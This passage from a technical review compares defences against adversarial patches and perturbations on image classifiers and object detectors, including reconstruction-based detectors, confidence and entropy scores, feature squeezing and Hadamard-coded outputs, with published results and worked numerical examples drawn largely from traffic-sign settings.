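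Even a well-calibrated region score will cause false alarms on some clean pictures that would pass under a whole-image score. A picture of a smooth wall with one dense bush might have an average error of 0.006 but an error of 0.12 on the bush, which is higher than the error on the patch in the example.

### An early test with very large patches

*Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks* (Deng, Rahman and Wright, 2020) applies an existing detector of digital attacks to patches. The detector rebuilds each picture from the features of the predicted class and measures the error over the whole picture. The paper sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of errors on clean test pictures, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%.

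Deng and colleagues simulated the patches. They optimised each one over many pictures, positions and rotations, then pasted it over 40% of each test picture, because smaller patches rarely fooled the classifiers. Averaging the reconstruction error over the whole picture hides the effect of such a large patch much less. With the errors from the earlier example, the mean would be 0.046.

On MNIST, a capsule network that Deng and colleagues had modified for better accuracy flagged 98.8% of patched digits, although only 2.6% of them fooled the classifier. An ordinary convolutional network flagged 18%. The fooling rates appear to count only pictures assigned to the attacker's chosen class, because at one setting on CIFAR-10 the reported rate is 2% for a network that misclassifies 19% of clean pictures. A patch that covered much of a digit may therefore have caused other errors that the fooling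 rate leaves out.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10. The detector-aware patches were also optimised to keep the reconstruction error low, and the figures are for the setting that worked best against each network.

| Network | Ordinary patch, flagged | Ordinary patch, fooled | Ordinary patch, fooled and missed | Aware patch, flagged | Aware patch, fooled | Aware patch, fooled and missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
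| Convolutional | 31% | 31% | 23% | 24% | 45% | 36% |
| Capsule | 55% | 56% | 27% | 19% | 57% | 47% |
| Modified capsule | 40% | 38% | 25% | 25% | 36% | 29% |

The best detector-aware patches fooled the classifier and escaped detection in 29% to 47% of cases. The rate was lowest for the modified capsule network, mainly because fewer patches fooled it. For all three networks, the detector missed about four in five of the patches that fooled the classifier. It still caught the rest, so Deng and colleagues are right to conclude that it keeps some of its power against such patches. The ordinary patches could also have been stronger, since the detector-aware ones fooled the convolutional network more often even though they also had to evade the detector.

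Deng and colleagues found that clean images had higher and more varied reconstruction errors on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and suggest cluttered backgrounds as a possible cause. So even an image with a patch covering 40% of it can have an error within the normal range.

### Blanking out suspicious blocks

NutNet, the system presented in *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), uses the reconstruction errors of image regions to remove patches instead of raising an alarm. It protects object detectors, which are networks that find and label the objects in a scene. An attacker may want to hide a real object, such as a pedestrian, or make the detector report a stop sign that isn't there.

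NutNet divides a 416 × 416 pixel picture into 1,024 blocks of 13 × 13 pixels and rebuilds each one with a very small autoencoder. Lin and colleagues chose this block size because patches in earlier attacks usually had to be at least about 1/30 of the picture's height to work. They warn that smaller blocks may cause false positives and larger ones may miss small patches.

An autoencoder trained only on clean blocks learned to copy almost anything, including patches. Blocks of random noise were therefore pasted into some training pictures, and the network was trained to output noise there instead of a copy. This resembles the push-and-pull method described earlier and has a similar side effect, because nothing in the training teaches the network to copy a harmless sticker but not an attack patch.

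NutNet blanks out a pixel only if both the average error of its block and the error at the pixel itself are large. The first condition keeps isolated high-error pixels in clean blocks from being blanked out, and the second makes the blanked area follow the patch's outline. The object detector then processes the altered image.

Lin and colleagues measured the results by average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its reports are correct. NutNet raised average precision from 49.3% to 72.6% for objects that patches were meant to hide, and lowered it from 80.1% to 2.0% for fake objects, where a lower figure is better. On clean pictures, performance dropped by 0.4%. The tests included both digital patches and printed ones 40 cm wide.

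The 0.4% loss is not a false-positive rate. Suppose each clean block has an independent 0.01% chance of exceeding the block threshold. With 1,024 blocks per picture, about 10% of clean pictures would contain at least one such block. NutNet would blank at most a few pixels in response, which may not affect any object. A detector that raised an alarm whenever a block exceeded the threshold would give a false alarm on about one clean picture in ten.

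### Regenerating the picture

Blanking can still remove something that matters. *AntiStyler* (2026), which proposes another patch defence, lists reduced performance on benign images as a common weakness of earlier ones. *DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this by replacing suspicious areas with newly generated content.

The DisPatch system lays a 32 × 32 grid over the picture and covers half the cells in a checkerboard pattern. A diffusion model fills in the covered cells from the visible ones. It then does the same for the other half, and the two sets of new cells together form a complete picture. DisPatch measures how much each pixel has changed, smooths the result, and sorts the pixels into two groups by the size of the change. It replaces only the group with larger changes.

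The sorting method, k-means clustering, always produces two groups. If four pixels in a clean picture changed by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, DisPatch would replace the last two. It therefore changes something in practically every clean picture, and it has no image-level alarm whose false-positive rate anyone could measure. Ma and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the new content looks natural. It may do more harm to a distant speed limit sign, where one cell could cover a whole digit and the model might draw a different digit.

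They compared several defences on 288 photographs of pedestrians, using three object detectors. The last column gives the mean squared change in areas without a patch.

| Defence | Average precision, clean | Average recall, clean | Average precision, attacked | Change outside patches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.939 | 0.718 | 0.686 | none |
| NutNet | 0.943 | 0.713 | 0.812 | 0.0011 |
| PAD | 0.939 | 0.715 | 0.872 | 0.0066 |
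| DisPatch | 0.951 | 0.705 | 0.893 | 0.0024 |

DisPatch gave the highest average precision on attacked pictures. On clean pictures, it slightly raised average precision but slightly lowered average recall, which measures how many of the real objects the detector finds. DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per picture, which is too slow for a moving car.

### Tests with printed patches

Ma and colleagues also printed a 12-inch-wide patch, attached it to a person and scored 600 video frames. The table shows how often the patch hid the person from two object detectors. The person counted as hidden unless the detector reported them with a confidence above 0.9, which is a strict threshold.

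| Defence | YOLOv3, indoors | YOLOv3, outdoors in light | YOLOv3, outdoors in shadow | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors in light | Faster R-CNN, outdoors in shadow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 99% | 80% | 100% | 42% | 43% | 36% |
| NutNet | 24% | 23% | 27% | 9% | 13% | 3% |
| PAD | 39% | 40% | 21% | 4% | 11% | 0% |
| DisPatch | 20% | 17% | 26% | 2% | 9% | 0% |

DisPatch and NutNet also performed almost equally on APRICOT, a public set of photographs of printed patches designed to make detectors report objects that aren't there. Of the patches that only had to produce some false object, 42% succeeded without a defence and 25% with either system. These results are good evidence that reconstruction can weaken printed patches, but they come from only a few designs.

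*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 defences against 13 attacks on 11 object detectors, mostly with patches pasted onto pedestrians. Without a defence, the average precision for detecting people was 31%. It rose to 77% with NutNet and 76% with PAD, but PAD took about 30 seconds per picture and NutNet less than a tenth of a second. NutNet was only average at marking where the patches were, so a defence can work well without outlining the patch precisely.

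Patches that looked natural were harder to remove. NutNet raised average precision from 34% to 72% against one well-known patch with an artificial pattern, but only from 71% to 81% against natural-looking patches made with a diffusion model. The natural-looking patches had done much less damage to begin with, so an attacker who uses one has a weaker attack that is harder to detect. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how much these patches differ from the others in overall appearance, because the amount of fine detail was about the same.

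The tests also included 30 kinds of printed patch, photographed with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres and from many angles. The attacks weakened with distance, and the defences did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of head-on, which is roughly the angle from which a car's camera usually views a sign. PAD did worse here than its digital results suggested, because it sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them from the picture, a false positive that could hide a pedestrian if the system were used in a car.

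The evidence on adaptive attacks is mixed. Lin and colleagues report that NutNet withstood them, because a patch that is easy to rebuild is less able to fool the object detector. Ma and colleagues found the same trade-off when they attacked DisPatch. However, Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could defeat most defences, and that NutNet was more vulnerable than a defence based on a diffusion model, whose randomness makes attacks harder to compute.

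### Patches that fool nobody

An alarm for a patch that doesn't affect the classifier still counts as a true alarm because someone attacked the image, but it doesn't help a driver. In the MNIST test by Deng and colleagues, about 96% of the patched digits raised an alarm but were not assigned to the attacker's class, so the high detection rate mostly shows that the detector can detect large patches.

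An image alone may not be enough to tell whether it is an attack, as the banana in the AutoDetect experiments shows. A banana sticker on a truck can make a network give the wrong answer if someone has poisoned its training data with bananas, but the same sticker may be harmless to an unpoisoned network.

A useful control would be to put ordinary stickers on the same objects, matched to the malicious ones in size and contrast, and count the alarms. If they raise as many alarms as the malicious stickers, the detector is responding to stickers in general and does not distinguish attacks from harmless ones.

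### Graffiti, dirt and loose signs

Attackers can deliberately make their changes to a sign harder to distinguish from ordinary marks. Eykholt and colleagues used stickers that looked like graffiti, and later attackers imitated leaves and the borders of signs. Signs also suffer ordinary damage. The National Highways inspection photographs that Mok and colleagues collected show vandalism, ageing and loose sign faces.

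These kinds of damage would probably affect a region score in different ways. Spray paint is compact and high-contrast, so it should look much like a malicious sticker. A loose sign face could shift the lettering and produce large errors along the edges of the letters. Fading changes the whole sign a little, so the largest slice error would be less useful for detecting it. Snow can cover most of a sign, which might push even a whole-image average over the threshold.

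No one appears to have published false-alarm rates for reconstruction detectors on signs with real graffiti, dirt or snow. The patch studies above compare attacked pictures mainly with clean ones. The closest figures come from SelfOracle's simulated drives in snow, rain and fog, but they cover whole road scenes and combine the different kinds of weather.

An engineer could estimate a detector's false-positive rate by running it on inspection photographs, but this first estimate would be very uncertain for rare kinds of damage. If the detector raised no alarms on 20 cases of vandalism, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. For the 184 loose sign faces, the same result would put the limit at about 1.6%.

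Another option is to train a detector on examples of both malicious patches and harmless damage. Kumar and Agarwal's results suggest that such a detector may not work on new attacks. They trained simple classifiers to separate clean pictures from those with one of their ten patches. Accuracy was about 99% when the test used the same patch as the training. When the test used the other nine, even the best method averaged only 80% on COCO and 77% on ImageNet, another large photo collection. An attacker could also make stickers that look like the graffiti the detector was trained to ignore. The detector would then have to determine whether the stickers had changed the output of the classifier under attack.

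## Detectors that read the classifier's own output

An output-based detector judges an image by the classifier's scores or probabilities, without reconstructing the image. A sticker or a dense bush that leaves those numbers unchanged raises no alarm, even if a VAE would reconstruct it badly. The detector's weakness is that it relies on the same output the attacker is trying to control.

### Confidence, entropy and energy

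The softmax function turns a classifier's raw class scores, or logits l, into probabilities P. It is the formula given earlier for MagNet, normally with the temperature T set to 1. Three simple scores follow from these numbers:

- maximum softmax probability = the largest Pᵢ
- entropy = −Σ Pᵢ · ln Pᵢ
- energy = −ln Σ exp(lᵢ)

A low maximum probability, high entropy, or high energy is suspicious. With three classes, entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln 3 (about 1.10), when all three are equally likely. The logits in the table are invented.

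| Picture | Logits: stop, yield, speed limit | Maximum probability | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear stop sign | 5, 2, 1 | 0.94 | 0.27 | −5.07 |
| Blurry stop sign | 2, 1.5, 1 | 0.51 | 1.02 | −2.68 |
| Unfamiliar object | 1, −2, −3 | 0.94 | 0.27 | −1.07 |
| Attacked stop sign | 2, 1, 5 | 0.94 | 0.27 | −5.07 |
| Strongly attacked stop sign | 1, 2, 12 | above 0.99 | below 0.01 | −12.00 |

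Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Each of the unfamiliar object's logits is 4 lower than the corresponding logit for the clear stop sign, so the two have the same softmax probabilities and we can distinguish them only by their energy.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the maximum softmax probability to find images that a classifier gets wrong or that come from an unfamiliar source. They did not test it on attacks. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.93 for distinguishing misclassified images from correctly classified ones, and 0.95 for distinguishing scene photographs from CIFAR-10 images. The probability itself is a poor measure of confidence, since their digit classifier gave random noise an average of 91% for its top class. It still worked for detection because real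 digits usually scored higher. A score similar to entropy gave nearly the same results.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed energy because a classifier's confidence, its maximum probability, can be almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar images. In one example, confidence was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.99 for a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. With thresholds that flagged 5% of CIFAR-10 images, confidence flagged an average of 49% of the images from six other datasets, and energy flagged 67%. The AUCs were much closer, at 0.91 for confidence and 0.92 for energy, and energy did worse than confidence on pictures of textures.

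In an attack detector, energy would therefore cause more false alarms on unfamiliar images than the maximum probability.

### Confident wrong answers

None of the three scores depends on *which* class has the highest logit. In the table, the attack rearranges the logits so that "speed limit" gets the 5, and every score is the same as for the clear stop sign. The stronger attack makes the image score as more normal than the untouched one, so a threshold that caught it would also flag the clear sign.

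Attacks that leave the classifier highly confident are easy to make. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, measured the confidence of a CIFAR-10 classifier. It averaged 92% on clean images, 97% to 98% on images altered by Carlini–Wagner attacks, and 95% on images altered by the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats a one-step attack in small steps. The average was only 73% for DeepFool and about 40% for an attack that changes a few pixels. On ImageNet, BIM raised the average by more, from 75% on clean images to 99.7%.

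A confidence score can catch an attack that stops just past the boundary between two classes, but the attacker can avoid the alarm by pushing the image further past it. Unattacked signs that are blurred, distant or half hidden by snow may well lower the classifier's confidence and raise false alarms.

### Feature squeezing

A consistency check alters the image slightly and measures how much the classifier's output changes. It works like comparing the classifier's predictions for an image and its autoencoder copy, but uses a fixed filter instead of a trained autoencoder.

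Xu and colleagues call their version feature squeezing and use three kinds of filter. The first reduces the number of colour levels. With 4 bits per colour, each value moves to the nearest multiple of 1/15, so 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.533, and a perturbation that changed one to the other disappears. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, which removes isolated extreme pixels. Non-local smoothing averages similar patches, even if they are far apart in the picture.

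The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the classifier's probabilities for an image and for its squeezed copy. If the probabilities are (0.05, 0.02, 0.93) for the image and (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) for the copy, the score is 0.85 + 0.03 + 0.88 = 1.76, out of a possible 2. With several filters, the detector uses the largest score. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images, aiming for at most 5% false positives.

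| Images | Successful attacks flagged | Failed attacks flagged | False positives | AUC, successful attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 98% | 20% | 4.0% | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85% | 22% | 4.9% | 0.96 |
| ImageNet | 86% | 25% | 8.3% | 0.94 |

With around 450 clean images for calibration and as many for testing, chance would not usually put the false-positive rate on ImageNet this far above the target. Photographs are also much harder than digits. Only 5% of clean digits scored above 0.0029, whereas the threshold for CIFAR-10 had to be 1.14, because the classifier gives some clean photographs a very different answer once squeezing has removed fine detail. Median smoothing alone lowered its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 95% to 89%. A distant speed limit sign, with digits only a few pixels wide, would probably be at similar risk of a false alarm.

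The detector was weakest against two of the simplest attacks, flagging 21% of successful FGSM images and 55% of successful BIM images on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues suspect that these perturbations are too large for the filters to remove. That explanation fits the FGSM result but not the BIM result, because BIM's perturbations on CIFAR-10 were smaller on average than those of a Carlini–Wagner attack that the detector caught at least 98% of the time.

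Xu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack by Warren He and colleagues on MNIST. With no limit on pixel changes, it succeeded on 68% of images, though often by making the digit unrecognisable. It succeeded on 1% when no pixel could change by more than 0.3. Choosing the filter's cutoff at random lowered the unlimited attack's success rate to 17%, but an attacker who planned for several cutoffs raised it to 47%.

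### A vote over video frames

Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*, used a consistency check to detect sticker attacks on real signs. They built on VisionGuard, an earlier detector for single images, which changes the picture's brightness and compares the classifier's probabilities before and after. Earlier tests had found that changing the brightness weakens sticker attacks. VisionGuard calculates the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities in both directions and uses the smaller value as its score. The new version runs this check on every frame in a window and raises an alarm if at least half the frames look attacked.

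Kaur and colleagues chose the thresholds using a set of clean and stickered signs, so this method needs examples of attacks. For a classifier trained on American signs from LISA, the threshold had a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 19%. They then used a phone to film stop, yield and 35 mph signs in daylight for about 12 seconds each, starting about 15 metres away. The stickers followed the method of Eykholt and colleagues. The table shows false-positive rates for clean signs and detection rates for stickered signs, both counted over frames.

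| Classifier and sign | Clean, one frame | Clean, last 30 | Clean, all so far | Stickered, one frame | Stickered, last 30 | Stickered, all so far |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| American, stop | 12.6% | 9.6% | 7.0% | 97.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| American, 35 mph | 14.6% | 4.2% | 1.4% | 95.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| American, yield | 7.4% | 0% | 0% | 86.3% | 90.2% | 83.3% |
| German, stop | 14.2% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 77.2% | 88.7% | 97.2% |

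Voting usually improved both rates, but by much less than it would if frames were independent. If each frame of the clean stop sign had an independent 12.6% chance of a false alarm, half or more of 30 frames would give false alarms in fewer than one in a million votes. The actual false alarm rate with voting was 9.6%, because mistakes recur from frame to frame here too. Kaur and colleagues prove that voting over enough frames does better than using a single frame, but the proof assumes independent frames.

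Voting over frames also assumes that the detector is right more than half the time. Another detector in the same tests, which compares predictions before and after removing noise, recognised only 34% of single frames of the stickered 35 mph sign. With voting over the whole video, this fell to 11%.

The rates for clean signs come from five videos per sign, so the 7.0% for the stop sign could come from a single video in which the detector wrongly flagged a third of the frames. None of the videos showed a sign with dirt or harmless stickers. In a separate test on ImageNet, Kaur and colleagues added patches designed to make a classifier label images as "toaster". At a threshold that caught 90% of the patched images, VisionGuard also flagged 14.8% of clean photographs.

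### Giving each class a codeword

An ordinary classifier has one output per class, so an attacker can succeed by raising a single logit. Error-correcting output codes spread the answer over several outputs. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (Song, Kang and Tay, 2021) explains that each class gets a codeword of zeros and ones, and the network predicts each bit separately. The predicted class is the one whose codeword is closest to those bits.

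Suppose there are four classes:

| Class | Codeword |
|---|---|
| Stop | 1111 |
| Yield | 1010 |
| Speed limit | 1100 |
| No entry | 1001 |

The first bit is 1 for every class, so it carries no information here. Each of the other bits indicates whether the sign belongs to a particular pair of classes: stop or speed limit for the second bit, stop or yield for the third, and stop or no entry for the fourth.

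Any two of these codewords differ in two places, so one wrong bit always produces an invalid word, although the decoder cannot identify which bit is wrong. Longer codes can also correct errors. In a Hadamard code of length L, where L is a power of two, any two codewords differ in L/2 places. The 43 classes of German signs would need 64 bits, so any two codewords would differ in 32 places, enough to correct 15 wrong bits. Song and colleagues point out that an attack may still flip many bits at once, since the parts of the network that predict them are not fully independent.

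A network's output can be uncertain and still be consistent. If a sign is a stop sign with probability 0.7 and a yield sign with probability 0.3, the bits should be 0.7 × 1111 + 0.3 × 1010, or (1, 0.7, 1, 0.7). Any valid set of class probabilities gives a mixture of codewords like this one, so an output that fits no such mixture is suspicious.

### The Hadamard detector

Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*, turned this inconsistency into a score. Let h be the network's output, with L values between 0 and 1, and let cₛ be the codeword for class s with each 0 replaced by −1. Decoding starts with a provisional probability for every class:

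Pₛ = (1/L) · Σ cₛⱼ · (2hⱼ − 1)

These numbers may be negative and need not add up to 1. The decoder therefore projects them onto the nearest valid set of probabilities, with distance measured by squared differences:

Qₛ = max( Pₛ − θ, 0 )

where θ is the number that makes the Qₛ add up to 1. Görnhardt and colleagues prove that this choice also requires the smallest squared correction to the network's bits. The leftover error is

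e = Σ |Qₛ − Pₛ|

For the four classes above, take the outputs (0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05) and (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1):

| | Stop | Yield | Speed limit | No entry | Leftover error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Output near 1010, provisional | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | |
| Output near 1010, projected | 0.025 | 0.925 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| Output near 1110, provisional | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | |
| Output near 1110, projected | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.6 |

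The output near 1010 is almost exactly the codeword for yield, so projection changes it little. The output near 1110 has inconsistent bits. Its second bit is consistent with stop or speed limit and its third with stop or yield, so together they suggest stop, but the fourth bit rules out stop.

An attack leaves a large error only if it changes the bits unevenly. To change a stop sign's output from 1111 to 1010, the codeword for yield, an attack must flip the second and fourth bits. If only the second flips, the output is 1011 and the leftover error is 1. If both change together, the halfway point is (1, 0.5, 1, 0.5), which is a valid even mixture of stop and yield and leaves no error. The end point also leaves no error, because 1010 is a codeword.

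Attackers can get close to such an end point. An earlier study reported that a coded network cut the success rate of a strong attack on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 29%. Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, then fooled coded networks into giving a chosen wrong class on 99% of CIFAR-10 images, 93% of German traffic signs and 72% of MNIST digits. Their attack could also make the networks as confident in the wrong class as they were in the right one on clean images. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the leftover error, but an output that matches the wrong codeword this well would leave very little.

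### Clean images with many uncertain predictions

Görnhardt and colleagues tested the detector on semantic segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a scene, and on object detectors. Their simplest score for an image is the leftover error averaged over its pixels or objects.

They found that this raw score would cause false alarms on clean images with many uncertain predictions. On clean street scenes, the leftover error tended to be larger where the highest class probability was low and the entropy was high. Under FGSM attacks, this pattern stayed much the same, but the error rose at every level of certainty. A large error therefore suggests an attack only if it is larger than usual for equally uncertain pixels.

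To correct for this, a small network trained on clean images predicts each pixel's leftover error from the pixel's highest probability and entropy. Görnhardt and colleagues built two scores from this network. The regression score is the average gap between the actual and predicted errors across the image, compared with the average for clean training images. The quantile score is the share of pixels whose error exceeds a predicted limit, set so that 85% of similar clean pixels stay below it.

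In an invented example, half the pixels of a clean street scene are in fog and have an error of 0.30, while the rest have 0.02, so the raw score is 0.16. An attacked scene in clear weather has an error of 0.08 at every pixel, so its raw score is only 0.08. Suppose the limit is 0.40 for pixels where the classifier is uncertain, such as the foggy ones, and 0.05 for pixels where it is confident. The quantile score is then 0 for the foggy scene and 1 for the attacked one. However, real fog could push errors above limits learned in clear weather.

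### Results for attacks and for noise

The table gives AUCs on Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset, pooled over five strengths of attack or noise. The Metzen attack is designed to make cars disappear by relabelling their pixels while leaving other labels unchanged. The entropy score and feature squeezing use a network with ordinary outputs.

| Score | FGSM | PGD | Metzen | Gaussian noise | Salt-and-pepper noise |
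|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Entropy | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Hadamard, quantile score | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

Entropy works well against FGSM and PGD here, probably because those attacks disrupt labels across the whole scene. It does slightly worse than guessing against the more selective Metzen attack. The quantile score comes close to feature squeezing on all three attacks, and it runs the main network once instead of three times. None of these attacks was designed to keep the leftover error low.

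Görnhardt and colleagues also want to detect noise, but an attack detector should ideally have an AUC of 0.5 in the two noise columns. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean Cityscapes images, the quantile score flagged 79% of FGSM images, 83% of PGD images and 32% of Metzen images. It also flagged 33% of images with Gaussian noise and 30% with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. An alarm from this detector would therefore not help distinguish the Metzen attack from harmless noise.

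The detector's AUC for Gaussian noise rose from 0.51 at the lowest strength, where the noise hardly affected the network's labels, to 0.91 at the highest, where it did affect them. The detector responds to damage to the output, whatever the cause. The only disturbances tested were these two kinds of artificial noise, so the results provide little evidence about rain, dirt or fog.

The separation was better on BDD100K, another set of driving scenes. There, the raw leftover error flagged 40% of FGSM images, 47% of PGD images and 21% of Metzen images, but only 8% and 7% of the noisy ones. On ADE20K, which has 150 classes and much more varied scenes, every score performed closer to chance.

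For object detectors tested on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, the regression score hardly responded to noise, with AUCs of 0.50 and 0.51. The AUC was 0.94 or 0.95 for attacks designed to make the network report nonexistent objects, mislabel real ones or make any kind of error. For an attack that made objects vanish, the AUC was 0.71, but at a 5% false-positive rate the score caught only 1.7% of attacked images, compared with the 5% that random alarms would catch. Görnhardt and colleagues explain that this attack makes the network predict background with high confidence, which leaves little inconsistency to detect.

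Part of the benefit comes from using outputs that can be inconsistent with each other, with or without a code. In one comparison on Cityscapes, entropy had an AUC of 0.73 over all attacks and noise. A network with one independent output per class, scored by its leftover error, reached 0.77, and the Hadamard code raised this to 0.80. The code did not measurably reduce accuracy on clean Cityscapes images, but reduced it slightly on BDD100K.

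The correction for uncertainty had mixed results. Over all attacks and noise, the quantile score raised the AUC of one segmentation network on Cityscapes from 0.77 to 0.80 but made almost no difference for another. On BDD100K, it lowered the second network's AUC from 0.71 to 0.65. The object detector used on Pascal VOC predicts too few objects per image for the quantile score to be reliable, but the regression score raised its AUC from 0.63 to 0.74. These figures average over all clean images, so they don't measure how many false alarms the correction prevents on the uncertain ones.

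## Reconstruction and output detectors compared on the same images

A VAE's reconstruction error depends on how familiar an image is to the VAE, while an output-based score depends on how the classifier responds to the image. The two can give different results, because a classifier may classify an unfamiliar image correctly and a familiar one incorrectly. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) treat detecting unfamiliar images and detecting the model's errors as separate tasks for a monitor that watches a runway-finding network. Citing earlier work, they point out that the first is at best a rough substitute for the second. Neither an unfamiliar image nor an error proves that there was an attack.

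### What each detector should flag

The four groups of images from the background section lead to different expectations for the two kinds of detector.

| Images | Should an attack detector raise an alarm? | Expected from reconstruction error | Expected from the classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and ordinary | No | No alarm | No alarm |
| Clean but unusual | No | Often a false alarm | A false alarm if the classifier is unsure |
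| Altered, answer unchanged | Only if the alteration is malicious | An alarm if the change is large enough | Usually no alarm |
| Altered, answer wrong | Only if the alteration is malicious | An alarm if the change is large enough | An alarm unless the wrong answer is confident and stable |

The first row holds almost by construction, since engineers set their thresholds on such images. The others need testing.

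### A fair test and the trouble with a single AUC

A fair comparison would use the same images, classifier and attacks for both detectors. The VAE and the classifier should also be trained on the same images, or an image could be unusual for one and ordinary for the other. A tester would set both thresholds on the same held-out ordinary images, so that each detector flags, say, 1% of them. The tester would then measure separate alarm rates for clean unusual images, harmlessly altered images, successful attacks and failed attacks. Failed attacks are counted separately because a VAE may flag them while an output-based detector does not.

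Published comparisons don't always set detectors' thresholds to the same false positive rate. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review that runs several detectors in one set of experiments, allows 5% false positives on MNIST for feature squeezing but only 1% for MagNet, so the two methods' detection rates on that dataset are not directly comparable.

An AUC does not depend on a choice of threshold, but it can hide how differently a detector performs on ordinary and unusual clean images. It is the share of pairs of one attacked and one clean image in which the attacked image gets the higher score. The AUC for a mixed set of clean images is therefore the average of the AUCs for each kind, weighted by how common that kind is. Suppose 90% of the clean images are ordinary and 10% are unusual. A VAE with an AUC of 0.95 against the ordinary images and 0.45 against the unusual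 ones has an overall AUC of 0.90. An output-based detector with an AUC of 0.90 against each kind has the same overall AUC. If snow then makes 60% of the clean images unusual, the VAE's overall AUC falls to 0.65 and the other detector's stays at 0.90.

### Steering networks in simulated weather

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared the VAE in SelfOracle, the driving monitor described earlier, with two measures of output uncertainty. The driving network it tested predicts a steering angle instead of a class, so it has no softmax probabilities. The paper measured uncertainty as the variance of several predictions for the same image. If five networks predict angles of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 15 degrees, the variance is about 25. If the last one predicts 2 degrees instead, the variance is 0.24.

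The predictions came from either an ensemble (a set of networks trained from different random starting weights) or one network run repeatedly with random parts switched off (dropout). The recordings contained 265 failures in the Udacity simulator. Some happened in extreme or moderate weather, and others in ordinary sunshine because the driving network itself was faulty. The table gives precision (the share of alarms that were correct) followed by the share of failures predicted, averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead.

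| Monitor | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Faulty network, sunshine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VAE | 72%, 95% | 44%, 84% | 65%, 57% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 22%, 96% | 26%, 83% | 63%, 95% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 42%, 100% | 91%, 89% | 100%, 92% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100%, 100% | 91%, 90% | 98%, 93% |

Grewal and colleagues conclude that ensembles outperform the VAE under all conditions, but in extreme weather only the ensemble of 50 did. The smaller ensembles' alarms were correct much less often than the VAE's.

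The VAE did worst with faulty networks on sunny roads, as expected, since it has no access to the driving network. It predicted 82% of these failures one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead, perhaps because the view becomes unusual only once the car is about to leave the road. The ensembles' success here is harder to interpret because Grewal and colleagues kept only networks that could drive several laps without trouble, and these appear to have scored images recorded while a different, faulty network was driving. If so, the ensembles, like the VAE, were responding to the view and not to the fault itself.

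The monitors also used different thresholds. Each used the planned false-positive rate that gave it the best results on the test recordings, which was 1% for the VAE and 0.1% for the ensembles. The test included no attacks, so it provides evidence about predicting failures but little about detecting tampering.

### Ambiguous, foreign, corrupted and attacked images

*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) tests a VAE's reconstruction error and image classifiers' softmax scores on the same images. It uses four network designs, each trained five times, on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures. The ambiguous images are computer-generated blends of two classes, such as a digit that could be a 0 or a 7. The training data included similar blends, so these images are familiar but still hard to classify. The "foreign" images are clothing shown to a digit classifier, or digits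 shown to a clothing classifier.

The table gives AUCs for separating each group from ordinary test images. The "Activations" score measures how far the classifier's internal activations are from those of training images in the predicted class.

| Images | MNIST, VAE | MNIST, entropy | MNIST, activations | Fashion, VAE | Fashion, entropy | Fashion, activations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
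| Ambiguous | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Foreign | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Corrupted | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Attacked | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.86 |

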